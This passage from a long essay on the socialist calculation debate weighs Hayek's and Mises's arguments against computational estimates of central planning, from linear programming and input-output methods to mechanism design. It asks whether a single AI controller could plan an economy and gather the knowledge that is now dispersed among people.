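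Mises had a better argument about time. Even a director who knows the ideal arrangement that the economy should eventually reach has to decide what to do today with inherited factories in the wrong places and workers trained for the wrong jobs. A planner who can calculate only the final state can't make that decision. But a computer with unlimited power could plan the whole transition, starting from the factories that exist. Mises's problem would then be a very large calculation, though the controller would still have to solve Hayek's problem of getting the facts.

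### How much information prices have to carry

Hayek gave his impression of how little people need to know, and mathematicians later turned part of it into theorems. The economist Leonid Hurwicz began this work around 1960. He imagined people who each know only their own tastes, skills and possessions, and asked how many numbers they would have to exchange to reach an efficient allocation, one in which nobody could gain without somebody else losing.

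A market needs surprisingly few. Let there be *N* people and *L* goods, one of which serves as money. Somebody announces *L* − 1 prices and proposes a trade for each person. Each person checks one thing, whether the proposed trade is the best he could make at those prices. The last person's trade is whatever balances everybody else's, so the total is

(*L* − 1) + (*N* − 1)(*L* − 1) = *N*(*L* − 1).

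For 1,000 people and 100 goods, that makes 99,000 numbers. If a planner instead asked for full preferences, and each person could have any of ten amounts of each good, each person would have to rank 10^100 combinations.

Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter (1974) showed that no process can reach efficient allocations throughout this class of economies using fewer numbers than the market does. Their proof rules out tricks that pack many numbers into one. James Jordan (1982) added that the market is the only process that reaches efficient allocations with this minimum and leaves nobody worse off than without trading.

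These theorems support Hayek's view that price-like numbers save a great deal of communication, but they are also consistent with Lange's view that a planning board could announce those numbers. The results don't depend on who owns the factories, so a controller could announce the same prices to its own factories and send no more messages than a market does. The theorems also count only the numbers needed to check that a set of prices is right, and finding those prices may take many rounds of messages.

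They also assume that people can divide goods into amounts as small as they like. Suppose two airlines want landing slots at two airports. The first would pay $10 million for the pair and nothing for one slot alone. The second needs only one slot and would pay $6 million for either. The first airline should get both. But the second airline will want a slot unless each costs at least $6 million, and the pair would then cost at least $12 million, more than the first will pay. No pair of separate prices gives both slots to the first airline, so the seller needs a price for the two together.

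Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal (2006) showed in *The Communication Requirements of Efficient Allocations and Supporting Prices* that, in general, any procedure that finds the best allocation of indivisible goods must also reveal a price for every possible bundle. These prices may have to differ between customers. With 30 items there are 1,073,741,823 bundles, and every extra item doubles the number.

Their result applies to planners as well as markets, as long as different people hold the valuations. In practice, both arrive at an allocation that is good enough, though not necessarily the best. A controller that already held all the valuations in one memory would not have to communicate them, but would still have to search through the bundles.

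### Markets in the laboratory

The theorems do not show how people find the right prices. Edward Chamberlin, a Harvard economist, tested this with students in the 1940s. They walked around the room and bargained in private, and they did not settle on the price that theory predicted. Vernon Smith, one of the students, later changed the rules. In his double auction, buyers and sellers publicly call out bids and offers, which anyone can accept. He also let the same group trade over several periods so that they could learn.

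In the first experiment Smith reported, in 1962, 11 buyers each had a card showing the most they could pay, from $3.25 down to 75 cents in steps of 25 cents. Eleven sellers had cards showing the least they could accept, over the same range. Nobody saw anybody else's card. Supply and demand would meet at $2.00, with six sales. The average price was $1.80 in the first trading period and $2.03 in the fifth, when there were six sales. The traders had come within a few cents of the price that an economist could calculate only by collecting every card.

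Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder (1993) tested how much of this success was due to the traders' intelligence by replacing people with computer programs that picked bids and offers at random between 1 and 200. One set of programs had a budget rule that stopped buyers from bidding more than the good was worth to them and sellers from accepting less than their cost. Across five markets, these programs achieved about 99 per cent of the possible gains from trade, compared with about 98 per cent for human traders in the same markets. Without the budget rule, the programs averaged about 78 per cent, and in one market they fell below 50 per cent.

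Markets evidently don't need clever traders to capture most of the gains from trade. But Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten (1997) found that random traders arrive at roughly the right price only when the supply and demand curves are symmetrical. In other markets their average price can be well off, even when most of the right sales take place. That would be a problem for Hayek's users of tin, who have only the price to go on.

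The experiments also leave out the part of the problem that most concerned Mises. Smith wrote the values on the cards himself. In a real economy, traders have to work out such values from other prices, as the motor factory did with copper. A controller could run double auctions among its own programs, but it would first have to give each program a budget and a value for copper, and it would have little need for the auctions if it could already set those correctly.

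Smith later found that even human traders do much worse with assets they can resell. With Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams (1988), he set up markets in a share that paid a dividend at the end of each period, usually for 15 periods. All the traders knew the odds of each dividend, so they could calculate what the share was worth. In 14 of 22 experiments the price still rose far above that value and then crashed. Experienced traders produced fewer bubbles, but some remained. This is a problem for Mises's argument, because he thought the prices of capital goods were indispensable, and owners hold those goods for future income and can resell them.

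### What market prices leave out

The most familiar failure of prices is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on somebody outside the deal. Suppose a coal plant sells electricity for $50 a megawatt-hour, and the smoke from each megawatt-hour does $30 of damage to the neighbours, while a clean plant charges $65 and harms nobody. Buyers choose coal, although its full cost is $80. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxes to correct such prices, and here a tax of $30 a megawatt-hour on the coal plant would make buyers switch. But a government has to estimate the damage before it can set the tax, because the damage has no market price.

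Mises recognised this limit. He wrote that the builder of a waterworks can count the income an area will lose from tourists, but not the beauty of the waterfall the works will spoil. He didn't think this mattered much, since people can weigh beauty or health directly against money when they have to choose. A single controller would have an advantage here, because it would own both the power station and everything downwind of it. Its accounts would cover all the damage, provided that its objective function counted it. If its only aim was to produce electricity, it would ignore the smoke, as buyers of cheap power do.

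Prices also reflect what people can pay. In a drought, a golf club may offer $4 for a cubic metre of water when a poor family can offer only $2 for water to cook with. The club gets the water, even though the market is working normally. Amartya Sen (1981), in *Poverty and Famines*, argued that people can starve because others can pay more, without any fall in the food supply. Bangladesh had a famine in 1974, when there was more food per head than in the years just before and after. Floods had destroyed the jobs of rural labourers, who could no longer afford rice. One remedy is to give people money and leave prices alone. Lange thought this would be easier under socialism, where nobody receives income from capital.

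Lange was more doubtful about prices as a guide to the distant future. In his later essay, he argued that today's prices reflect today's incomes and techniques, and that a large investment changes both. It can even create new wants, as the television industry created the demand for television sets. He therefore wanted planners to take long-term investment out of the market and guide it by shadow prices calculated for future years. But a planner in 1920 could not have calculated the future shadow price of a television valve, just as an investor could not have looked up its market price.

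Even today's prices cannot contain everything that people know, as Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz (1980) proved in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*. Suppose a trader pays a geologist to find out that a tin mine is nearly empty. He buys tin before the news spreads, which pushes up the price. If the price immediately revealed everything he knew, other traders could learn it from the price for free, and he would never recover the geologist's fee. But if nobody hired geologists for that reason, the price would contain no information about the mine, and hiring one would become profitable again.

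In their model, the price reflects only part of what informed traders know. People also buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the mine, such as needing cash, so others can't infer all of the information from the price, and informed traders can earn back what they paid for it. The more the information costs, the fewer people buy it and the less the price reveals.

A single controller would not face this dilemma. It would receive the whole benefit of the geologist's report, so it could pay for every survey worth more than its cost and act on the results without revealing information to rivals. But in a market, the chance of a profit leads people to investigate without being asked, whereas the controller would have to decide for itself which mines to survey.

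## Could a powerful enough computer work out the plan?

Suppose a single controller knows every fact it needs: what each factory can make and from which inputs, how much of each resource exists, and what every product is worth. Hayek thought only a problem of logic would then remain, but some problems of logic take longer to solve than any planner can wait.

### Linear programming

In 1939, the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich found a way to state the problem. According to the anarchist think tank C4SS, he was assigned to plan production for the plywood industry. His method, linear programming, finds the plan with the highest total value that the available resources allow. It requires everything to be proportional, so that twice as many tables take exactly twice as much wood.

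Imagine an economy that makes only ploughs and stoves. A plough is worth 3 and takes 2 tonnes of steel and 1 day of labour. A stove is worth 4 and takes 1 tonne of steel and 3 days of labour. There are 100 tonnes of steel and 150 days of labour. With *x* ploughs and *y* stoves, the planner has to maximise

3*x* + 4*y*

while keeping within the supplies of steel and labour:

2*x* + *y* ≤ 100 and *x* + 3*y* ≤ 150.

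If the economy made only ploughs, it would run out of steel after making 50, worth 150 in total. If it made only stoves, it would run out of labour after making 50, worth 200 in total, and half the steel would be left over. The best plan is to make 30 ploughs and 40 stoves, which uses all the steel and labour and is worth 250.

Kantorovich discovered that such a plan yields shadow prices for its inputs. Let a tonne of steel be worth *u* and a day of labour *v*. In the best plan, the inputs to each product are worth exactly as much as the product, so 2*u* + *v* = 3 for ploughs and *u* + 3*v* = 4 for stoves, which means *u* and *v* are both 1. We can check this by adding a tonne of steel. The best plan becomes 30.6 ploughs and 39.8 stoves, which are worth 91.8 + 159.2 = 251, a gain of 1. The fractions are products still unfinished at the end of the month. An extra day of labour also adds 1.

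So a tonne of steel is worth one day of labour in this economy, though nobody has traded either. Mises's railway engineers needed this kind of ratio to choose between the tunnel and the longer line. Shadow prices also let a manager judge a new product without reworking the plan. A pump that takes 2 tonnes of steel and 2 days of labour uses inputs worth 4, so it is worth making only if its value is above 4. But the prices hold only within limits. Beyond 300 tonnes, more steel would be worth nothing, because no labour would be left to work it.

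The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, notes that a planner can add a limit on pollution in the same way. The shadow price of that limit is the value of the extra output that slightly more pollution would allow.

He also stresses that the plan depends on the values in the objective function. If a stove were worth 10 instead of 4, the best plan would be 50 stoves and no ploughs, and the shadow price of steel would fall to zero. Kantorovich avoided this by maximising output in fixed proportions, such as three ploughs for every four stoves, but somebody still has to choose those proportions in advance.

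### Balancing the plan

In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange called the market a pre-electronic computing device and claimed that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second, but he did not count the equations. The economist Alec Nove later wrote that the Soviet Union had 12 million distinct products. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* reports that Nove also quoted a Soviet economist who thought the world's entire population would need millions of years to solve the equations for Ukraine's plan alone.

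The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell, who have argued for computerised socialist planning since the early 1990s, think such estimates rest on bad methods. They start from an input-output table, which lists how much of every product goes into one unit of each other product. If *A* is the table, *d* the goods that people are to receive and *x* the total output of each product, then

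*x* = *Ax* + *d*.

Output has to cover what production uses up as well as what people receive. A computer can calculate the output needed in rounds. Suppose people are to receive 100 cars, each car takes a tonne of steel, and making a tonne of steel uses up a tenth of a tonne of steel in worn-out machinery. The cars need 100 tonnes, making that steel takes another 10, making those 10 takes 1 more, and so on. After four rounds the total is 111.1 tonnes, within about 0.01 per cent of the exact answer.

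Each round takes little computation because the table is sparse, meaning that nearly all its entries are zero. Cottrell, Cockshott and Michaelson explain in *Is Economic Planning Hypercomputational?* that most products need only a few others as direct inputs, so the computer can store those entries and skip the rest. P2P Foundation's *Labour Algorithms* gives the example of a steelworks, which does not use yogurt.

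With a million products, the full table has a trillion entries, and solving it with the method schools teach for simultaneous equations would take about 670 quadrillion operations. If each product has 100 direct inputs, only 100 million entries are nonzero, and 50 rounds take about 10 billion operations. A desktop computer could do that in seconds. In *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, Samothrakis (2020) reports from his experiments that planning for 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods would be trivial on ordinary hardware.

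But a balanced plan is not necessarily a good one. An ordinary input-output table contains one recipe for each product, so it can show how much steel a tunnel needs but not whether to build the tunnel. Choosing between recipes requires linear programming or a similar method, which takes more computation.

### 480 trillion equations

*Central Planning's Computation Problem* (Lucas Engelhardt, 2013) gives the most pessimistic estimate. Engelhardt calculated how long a computer would take to distribute 80,000 consumer goods among six billion people so as to maximise their total satisfaction. He left out production and assumed that everyone's preferences were available to the computer as exact formulas on a common scale. The problem has one unknown for each combination of person and good, which makes 480 trillion equations. Even with the combined power of the world's 500 fastest computers, solving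 them would take 10.5 quintillion years.

Nearly all of that time comes from his method, Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time from the equations. A problem ten times as large takes a thousand times as long. Cottrell (2021), in *Critique of Engelhardt on planning*, pointed out that the method does not fit the problem, since it could allocate somebody a negative number of shoes.

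Cottrell's own method starts by giving everyone an equal share of each good. It then works out how much each person would gain from slightly more, moves the good from people who would gain less than average to those who would gain more, and repeats until total satisfaction hardly rises. With 10,000 people and 10,000 goods, this took three or four rounds and about a minute on one core of a desktop computer. From this he estimated that a supercomputer doing a quadrillion operations a second would need about five minutes for Engelhardt's world.

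But Cottrell had made the problem easier. In Engelhardt's version, the value of one good may depend on another. For example, a baseball bat is worth more to somebody who has a ball. Cottrell's formula left this out, so his computer could allocate bats without considering balls. Cwik and Engelhardt (2023), in *Revisiting the Computation Problem*, restored these dependencies and recalculated the times for the 2013 machines.

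| Method | Time for 80,000 goods and 6 billion people |
|---|---|
| Gaussian elimination | 10.5 quintillion years |
| Cottrell's method, with no connections between goods | 0.006 seconds |
| Cottrell's method, with every good connected to every other | about 8 minutes |

So Engelhardt no longer defends his original figure as the time needed to solve the problem. But Valentin Boboc, an economist at the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, repeats it as an argument against planning by AI.

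Cwik and Engelhardt then enlarged the problem to 373 million goods, the number on sale at Amazon, and 8.2 billion users, including businesses. They calculated that a computer performing a quintillion operations a second would need 108,529 years. That figure appears to be a thousand times too high, as does their estimate that the same computer would need almost a day for 59,272 goods. By their own formula, the smaller problem is three-quarters the size of the one the 2013 machines could solve in eight minutes, and the newer computer is more than four times as fast, so it should need about a minute and a half. The same correction reduces 108,529 years to about 109.

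Even the 109-year figure applies only if each of the 373 million goods affects the value of all the others, so that, for example, how much a person values lettuce depends on how many spanners he owns. If each good affected only 100 others, the same computer could make one pass through the problem in about 15 minutes.

Aggregation would reduce the computation far more. In a consumer-led economy, people would choose their own shoes in shops, so the controller would not have to decide how many each person gets. Cottrell notes that nearly all socialist theorists have wanted some kind of market for consumer goods. With such a market, the controller would need 80,000 totals instead of 480 trillion individual allotments. If the totals came from 80,000 linear equations, the 2013 machines could solve them in less than a hundredth of a second, even by Gaussian elimination. Engelhardt himself credits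 markets with a "division of computation", in which each shopper solves a small part of the problem.

### A plan for 12 million products

Shalizi's estimate is a better test, because it includes the choice between methods of production. He started from Nove's 12 million products. A winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow until a train has moved it, so a plan has to treat coats in the two cities as different goods. With 1,000 locations, the plan has to set 12 billion quantities.

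The best guarantee Shalizi knew for the running time of linear programming was proportional to

(*m* + *n*)^1.5 × *n*² × log(1/*ε*),

where *n* is the number of quantities to decide, *m* the number of limits and *ε* the error that the planner will accept. If *m* grows in step with *n*, the time grows as *n*^3.5, and a problem 1,000 times as large takes about 30 billion times as long. In 2012, good commercial software could handle 12 million quantities in a few minutes on a desktop computer. Shalizi generously reduced this to one second, and the full plan still took about 1,000 years.

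A less exact plan would save little time, because the computing time depends on the error only through its logarithm. Accepting an error of one part in a thousand instead of one in a million would only halve the time. Calculating only the shadow prices and letting firms trade at them would not help either, because no known method finds the prices faster than the plan.

Computers have become much faster since then. To be finished within a year, Shalizi's plan would need a machine 1,000 times as fast as his imaginary one, or about 300,000 times as fast as the 2012 desktop if the desktop's "few minutes" were five. The supercomputer in Cwik and Engelhardt's example is roughly 200 million times as fast as one desktop core. It would finish the plan in about half a day if the work could be divided perfectly among its processors, but in practice it would take longer because some steps have to wait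 for the results of others.

Software can improve even faster than hardware. The mathematician Martin Grötschel found that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, thanks to better methods as well as faster machines.

More detail could cancel out these gains. With a million locations instead of 1,000, the half-day would become tens of millions of years, unless the planner found a short cut. Shalizi considered dividing the economy into parts and planning each one separately, but rejected the idea because every industry competes for the same workers, and an economy planned in pieces that ignore one another looks much like a set of firms. However, his formula gives the time for the hardest problems of a given size. Cottrell and colleagues note that the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programmes, can take exponentially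 long in the worst case but is much faster on most practical problems. Good software can also take advantage of the fact that most products have few direct connections to others, even though everything in an economy may be connected indirectly.

Planners can also reduce the detail by planning coats for a whole region and leaving regional computers to divide them among local shops. But Kantorovich thought the input-output tables of the American economist Wassily Leontief were too crude for planning because they lumped together huge parts of the economy. Planners who treat all coats as one good may send children's coats to a town of pensioners.

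### Whole factories and fixed costs

Linear programming assumes that a planner can always do half of one plan and half of another. An airline can't fly half an aeroplane from Moscow to Novosibirsk, and the flight costs almost as much with ten passengers as with a hundred. Fixed costs like these create increasing returns, meaning that the average cost falls as output rises. No general method solves such problems efficiently. If a controller has to decide whether to build a factory at each of 50 sites, there are about 1,100 trillion combinations. A computer checking a billion a second would take 13 days to check them all. With 100 sites, it would take 40 trillion years. Planning software can rule out many combinations without checking them, but it may find only a good plan instead of the best one.

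Shadow prices also become less useful. Suppose a mill costs $100 million to build and can then make steel for $400 a tonne. Once it is running, customers who value steel at $450 a tonne should get some. But if the mill charges $400, it will never earn back the $100 million, so the planner cannot tell from the price of one more tonne whether the mill was worth building. It has to compare a whole plan with the mill to a whole plan without it.

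Markets don't solve this problem either. A private owner who charged $400 would go bankrupt, so he charges more and turns away some customers who would have paid what their steel cost to make. According to Shalizi, the usual results of increasing returns include monopoly and lasting advantages for whoever grew first. Andrew Carnegie's fortune came from increasing returns in steel.

### Do markets compute anything better?

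Cottrell and colleagues extend this reply to the market as a whole. In some economic models, the number of steps needed to find the equilibrium that is best for society grows exponentially with the number of people. Doubling the population would double the number of people working on the problem but square the number of steps. So if planners can't find this equilibrium, markets can't either. Real markets work anyway, so they must be doing something less demanding, and a planner could aim for that instead.

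The same paper argues that a computer can do any calculation that people can do together through a market. That seems right in principle, but it doesn't show that the computer would be fast enough. Billions of people work on the market's problems at the same time, each using their own brain.

The strongest result on the market's side comes from the economist Robert Axtell. As Shalizi describes it, Axtell showed that people who trade in pairs can come close to a set of equilibrium prices in a time proportional to *n*² × log(1/*ε*), faster than any known central method. If the problem grows 1,000 times larger, trading in pairs takes a million times as long, while linear programming takes 30 billion times as long.

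The two methods solve different problems, however. Trade in pairs ends when nobody can find another deal that suits both sides, and the final allocation depends on who met whom. A farmer who meets a desperate buyer first may finish richer than his equally skilled neighbour. A linear programme finds the highest value of a stated objective, which takes more computation. Axtell's result shows that decentralised exchange can reach an acceptable outcome quickly, but not that it reaches the best one.

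Some critics of planning make the stronger claim that no computer could work out the plan, however fast it was. The economist Robert Murphy argued that planners who wanted to match the market would have to publish prices for every conceivable good, including weekend trips to Mars, and that such a list would be too long even for an infinite sheet of paper. Cottrell and colleagues answered that no shop or capitalist considers every conceivable good either. An economy makes a finite number of products at any one time, and the price of everything else can wait until somebody thinks of it. (How a planner would find new products is another matter.)

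*The Incompleteness of Central Planning* bases a similar claim on the incompleteness theorems of the logician Kurt Gödel, which show that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. But existing methods will eventually solve any finite linear programme, so an impossibility proof would have to concern a broader problem. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues, 2026) begins to restate Mises's theory in formal logic, but leaves for future work the question of whether any procedure could always solve a policy-maker's problem.

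### Uncertainty and constant replanning

The controller may know every present fact and still not know whether it will rain. A sensible plan allows for several possible futures, and each event that may or may not happen doubles their number. Ten such events give 1,024 possible futures, and 20 give more than a million. The controller can simplify by preparing for a sample of them and keeping reserves. Markets simplify too, since no farmer can buy insurance against every combination of weather, war and fashion.

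Boboc objects that even a perfect plan would describe only a single moment. A plan that takes a year to calculate is a year out of date when it is finished. The controller could plan many days at once, but steel on Monday and steel on Tuesday would then count as different goods. In Cwik and Engelhardt's version of the problem, doubling the number of goods makes the calculation four times as long.

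Samothrakis proposes recalculating the plan every night. Factories would report each day how their use of inputs changes as they make more, since the second pound of cheese may take less milk than the first. The computer would draw up a plan for the year ahead, the factories would carry out one day of it, and the computer would then make a new plan based on what had actually happened. His proposal covers only necessities, for which demand changes slowly, and assumes that everyone cooperates. A nightly plan could be too slow for a power grid, where supply has to match demand from second to second, but local controls could make those adjustments between plans.

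### A planner against simulated markets

In June 2026 Ricardo Alonzo Fernández Salguero published *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, which simulates planning and markets in the same artificial economies, each with 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner has demand figures with an average error of about 3 per cent, uses an input-output table to calculate the output needed, and gives priority to essential goods. In the market, firms produce more when they expect higher profits, and prices respond to shortages over ten rounds. A second market, which he calls a meta-market, has steadier prices and larger reserves.

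A separate part of the program scores each system on 11 kinds of loss, including unmet needs, inequality, pollution and violations of rights. Over ten economies, the planner's average loss was 0.102, against 0.307 for the market and 0.268 for the meta-market. The planner also had the lowest loss in five other economies and under all 25 sets of weights for the losses. In a simulated fuel crisis, it left about 8 per cent of essential demand unmet, while the market left 78 per cent.

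Fernández Salguero himself warns that the design favours the planner. The program assigns firms to sectors at random, and in a typical economy 61 of the 150 sectors have no firm. No new firm can enter them, whatever customers would pay. Such a market would leave many needs unmet however well its prices worked.

The planner is also the only one to use the input-output table. The firms don't buy inputs from one another, so a shortage of steel cannot raise the price of cars. This removes most of what Hayek thought prices were for. The scoring adds another bias because it compares the planner's total output with what consumers want, so steel that should go into making cars counts as if consumers had received it.

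Two of the planner's successes are built into the program. One rule raises the planner's supply of essential goods towards 94 per cent of demand wherever capacity allows, and unmet demand for these goods is one of the main losses in the score. The program's market has no comparable rule, though real governments with market economies ration fuel and keep emergency stocks. The program also sets the planner's violations of rights to zero, whatever the planner does.

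Fernández Salguero simulated 100 more economies and the planner won in all of them, but these economies had the same biases as the earlier ones. He also had the program search for conditions in which the planner would do worse than the meta-market. Under one set of weights in an economy short of capacity, the planner's loss rose to 96 per cent of the meta-market's. The search tried only 18 steps for each type of economy, so it could easily have missed such conditions.

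The simulation is more informative about computing. A separate test solved the equations for 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second, and Fernández Salguero concludes that calculation is not what limits planning. For a fairer contest, he proposes making the planner and the firms depend on the same supplies of inputs and letting new firms enter any sector. He expects the planner would then win less often.

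## Could one AI gather the knowledge that is now spread among people?

A computer can solve a linear programme only after somebody has entered figures such as how much steel a plough takes and what a stove is worth. Hayek argued that no planner could collect enough of these figures. In 2026 the *Financial Times* columnist Martin Sandbu suggested that AI might make prices unnecessary by predicting what people want and what producers can make at what cost. His suggestion is quoted here from a hostile blog post, Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*.

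The answer depends on the kind of knowledge. Some facts are already on record. People also have know-how they can't fully explain and preferences they have never told anyone. Other facts don't exist until somebody has tried something.

### Facts on record

Hayek objected that statistics lump together things that differ. That objection is much weaker now, because a planner with computers can use individual records without first adding them up. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to Walmart's data centre in Bentonville, Arkansas, where software analyses detailed sales records. They think it can now notice surplus stock, a half-empty lorry or a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream better than a local shopkeeper can. A single controller would have even better records, since it would own every machine and no company could keep its figures secret.

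Streetwise Professor points out, however, that Sandbu's AI is supposed to learn from the prices in vast numbers of transactions, which would no longer take place once the AI was allocating resources itself. The AI would still have records of quantities, such as how many tonnes of copper the pipe factory used last month. But if copper had never been expensive enough to make the factory try plastic, those records would not show that it could switch. A planner needs to know what people could do in new circumstances, which records of their past behavior don't show. An AI that understood pipes could work out the switch to plastic from the engineering, but only if it considered the possibility.

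### Know-how

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". The Cosmos Institute gives the example of riding a bicycle, which has little to do with knowing the physics of balance.

The AI company Thinking Machines holds that central planning would fail however intelligent the planner was, because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately". The source is a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by DBx (2026) on the blog Café Hayek.

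Polanyi also thought that theory could not replace a driver's skill. He may have been right about theory, but cars now drive themselves because engineers trained software on recordings of driving, without needing drivers to explain what they did. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that AI can learn other kinds of expertise from transcripts of conversations and recordings of where experts look. An automated economy would need to copy less human skill. A controller whose robots do the welding needs them to weld well, but it doesn't need to know what human welders knew, and it already has whatever its robots learn on the job.

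An essay from the Cosmos Institute treats driving as an easy case because it mostly involves seeing and moving. A harder case is a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a customer asks for more time to repay a loan. She notices his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how this meeting differs from earlier ones, all at once. A model trained on such meetings would have only what somebody chose to record, perhaps the transcript, some accounts and whether he repaid, but not the handshake. The essay accepts that a system might learn from its own dealings with customers, but argues that the manager attends so closely because her reputation is at risk and she can't please everyone. It adds that a system cannot use its reward function to judge whether that function rewards the right things.

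That last objection concerns aims more than knowledge, and it applies to any controller with a badly chosen objective function. A bank could test the claim about the manager's judgement by having a model and a manager assess the same requests and seeing who predicted repayment better. It would never learn, however, whether the customers it turned away would have repaid.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledged in 2025 that people still folded laundry more reliably than machines, read faces and voices better, and needed fewer examples to learn something new. People also coped better with rare cases, such as unusual diseases on a scan. Rare cases matter because there are so many kinds. If a factory has 1,000 possible faults and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring on a given day, it will have a fault about every ten days, usually one new to that factory. But a controller running a million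 similar factories would encounter each kind of fault about 100 times a day. Pooling experience solves much of this problem, except where the circumstances are unique to one place.

### Preferences

According to Streetwise Professor, Sandbu takes the success of behavioural algorithms as evidence that AI can uncover what individuals want. Streetwise Professor accepts that AI might predict which car he would buy from his income and past purchases. He doubts that it could know how he weighs leisure against what he could buy by working more, a preference that may change from day to day. That preference would matter less if nobody had to work. Robson and Tosi go further in *AI and Political Economy*, arguing that a planning AI would have to track the thoughts of everyone in the world economy in real time, because even the value of water depends on what people could have instead.

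Shops don't know what each customer will buy, and a controller wouldn't need to either. Suppose 10,000 people decide independently whether to buy an umbrella this month, each with a 30 per cent chance of buying one. Sales will average 3,000 with a standard deviation of about 46, so a stock of 3,100 will be enough more than 98 times in 100. The calculation fails in a wet month, when everybody is more likely to buy, but shops have the same problem and keep spare stock for it.

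People who don't know their own preferences are a harder problem. The Adam Smith Institute's *Does AI make central planning work?* points out that people may not know what they would choose until they have the choice in front of them, and that many of us have left a shop with something quite different from what we went in for. A consumer-led economy would still give people such choices. In a custodial economy, where the AI decides what each person receives, it would have no purchases to learn from, so it would have to ask people what they wanted or watch how they used what it gave them.

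Richer data about people's wants also doesn't require a single owner. New Left Review's *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data* discusses a pro-capitalist book that predicts data will replace prices as the economy's main organising principle, while people continue to deal with one another directly.

### Why people misreport, and how to stop them

A planner who asks people what they want or know may get dishonest answers. Companies already design accounting systems and pay schemes to find out what their employees know, and Streetwise Professor asks why an AI should find this easy when companies find it difficult. Copies of the AI that shared its aims would not deceive it, but people would still have their own interests and might.

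Suppose the AI has one cottage to allocate for a week in August, and three families want it. The week is worth $900 to the Adamses, $700 to the Bakers and $400 to the Clarks. If the AI gives the cottage free to whichever family claims to value it most, all three will exaggerate. If it charges the winners whatever they said the week was worth, the Adamses will understate their figure, and if they go too low, the Bakers will get the cottage.

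The economist William Vickrey analysed a solution in 1961. In a second-price auction, everybody submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If the families bid honestly, the Adamses get the cottage for $700. Bidding $1,000 instead would change nothing, and bidding $650 would lose them a week worth $200 more to them than its price. The Bakers could win by bidding $950, but they would then pay $900 for something worth $700 to them. A family's bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays if it does, so it does best to bid honestly whatever the others bid.

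Mechanism design is the study of rules that give people good reason to tell the truth. Vickrey's rule extends to several goods if each winner pays the amount that others lose because he wins. In the landing slot example, the airline that needs both slots would get them and pay $6 million, the amount the other airline loses by getting neither.

A controller therefore doesn't need private owners to get honest answers, and it may even have an advantage over them. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether they should trade, no voluntary scheme can ensure that every worthwhile trade happens without an outside subsidy. The seller gains by overstating his valuation and the buyer by understating hers. A controller that already owns the cottage needs honest answers only from the families.

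These rules work only if the families can spend the $700 on something else, since otherwise the payment means nothing to them. Even then, richer families will bid more, and bidders can collude.

A further problem is that people know a single controller will remember their answers. Once it has learned that the week is worth $900 to the Adamses, it could charge them at least $890 next year. If they expect this, they have a reason to bid low now, much as Soviet factory managers hid spare capacity to avoid higher targets. A family that distrusts its landlord can normally look for another, but there would be no alternative to the controller, so people would bid honestly only if they trusted it never to use the information against them.

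Electricity markets already combine central calculation with private reports. Streetwise Professor describes how American grid operators collect offers from power producers and bids from buyers for each location and each hour, or sometimes every five minutes. A program then decides which plants will run. He compares the system to Lange's kind of socialism, since one operator draws up the whole schedule. But the operator relies on figures from companies that own the plants and lose money if they sell power for less than it costs to produce. A controller that owned the plants could read their condition from instruments, but would still have to work out what the fuel was worth.

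### Facts that nobody knows yet

Hayek's 1945 essay had mostly concerned facts that somebody already knew. In his 1968 lecture *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (translated into English by Marcellus Snow in 2002), he described competition as a way of discovering facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused. He said that if anyone really knew everything economists treat as given, competition would be a highly wasteful way of adjusting to it. A planner cannot collect facts that nobody knows, whatever sensors it has.

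Several critics of AI planning rely on this argument. Boettke (2023) uses it against "technosocialism", the hope that better computing has made socialism feasible. In *Can AI fulfil the dream of central planning?*, Boboc replies to the *Financial Times* that people discover their preferences and the best use of resources by trading in markets. A planner who replaced the markets would therefore eliminate the source of his own data.

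The Cosmos Institute illustrates this with the Walkman, which Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched in 1979 over the objections of the rest of the company. Sony's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), a reply to Sandbu by the Dutch pension investor APG, gives the example of the iPhone, which consumers were not asking for in 2006. People came to want both products partly because somebody had made them.

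The economist Israel Kirzner pointed out that people can have the facts they need without noticing what to do with them. In a story of his that the Cosmos Institute retells, a mother pays a travelling salesman five dollars for a toy that calms her teething child, then sees that it is only some marbles in a clear plastic container. She had everything she needed to make one at home for less than a dollar, but she had never thought of it.

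These examples show that some knowledge comes only from trying things, but not that only separate owners can try them. Morita overruled his own company, and a central controller could do the same. It could also make 5,000 tape players and see whether anyone wanted them. A tireless machine might be good at spotting a use for spare marbles. APG accepts that AI can experiment, but asks who would decide which ideas to test and which failures deserve a second chance. In a market, millions of companies, investors and customers decide independently, but if a single controller thought little of an idea, nobody else could try it.

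Hayek's claim is also hard to test, because nobody can list the undiscovered facts and count how many of them people discover through competition. And some discoveries do harm. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) argues that innovation has unpredictable consequences, so rapid discovery does not prove that free markets serve the common good.

### A wholesaler who no longer needs the retailer

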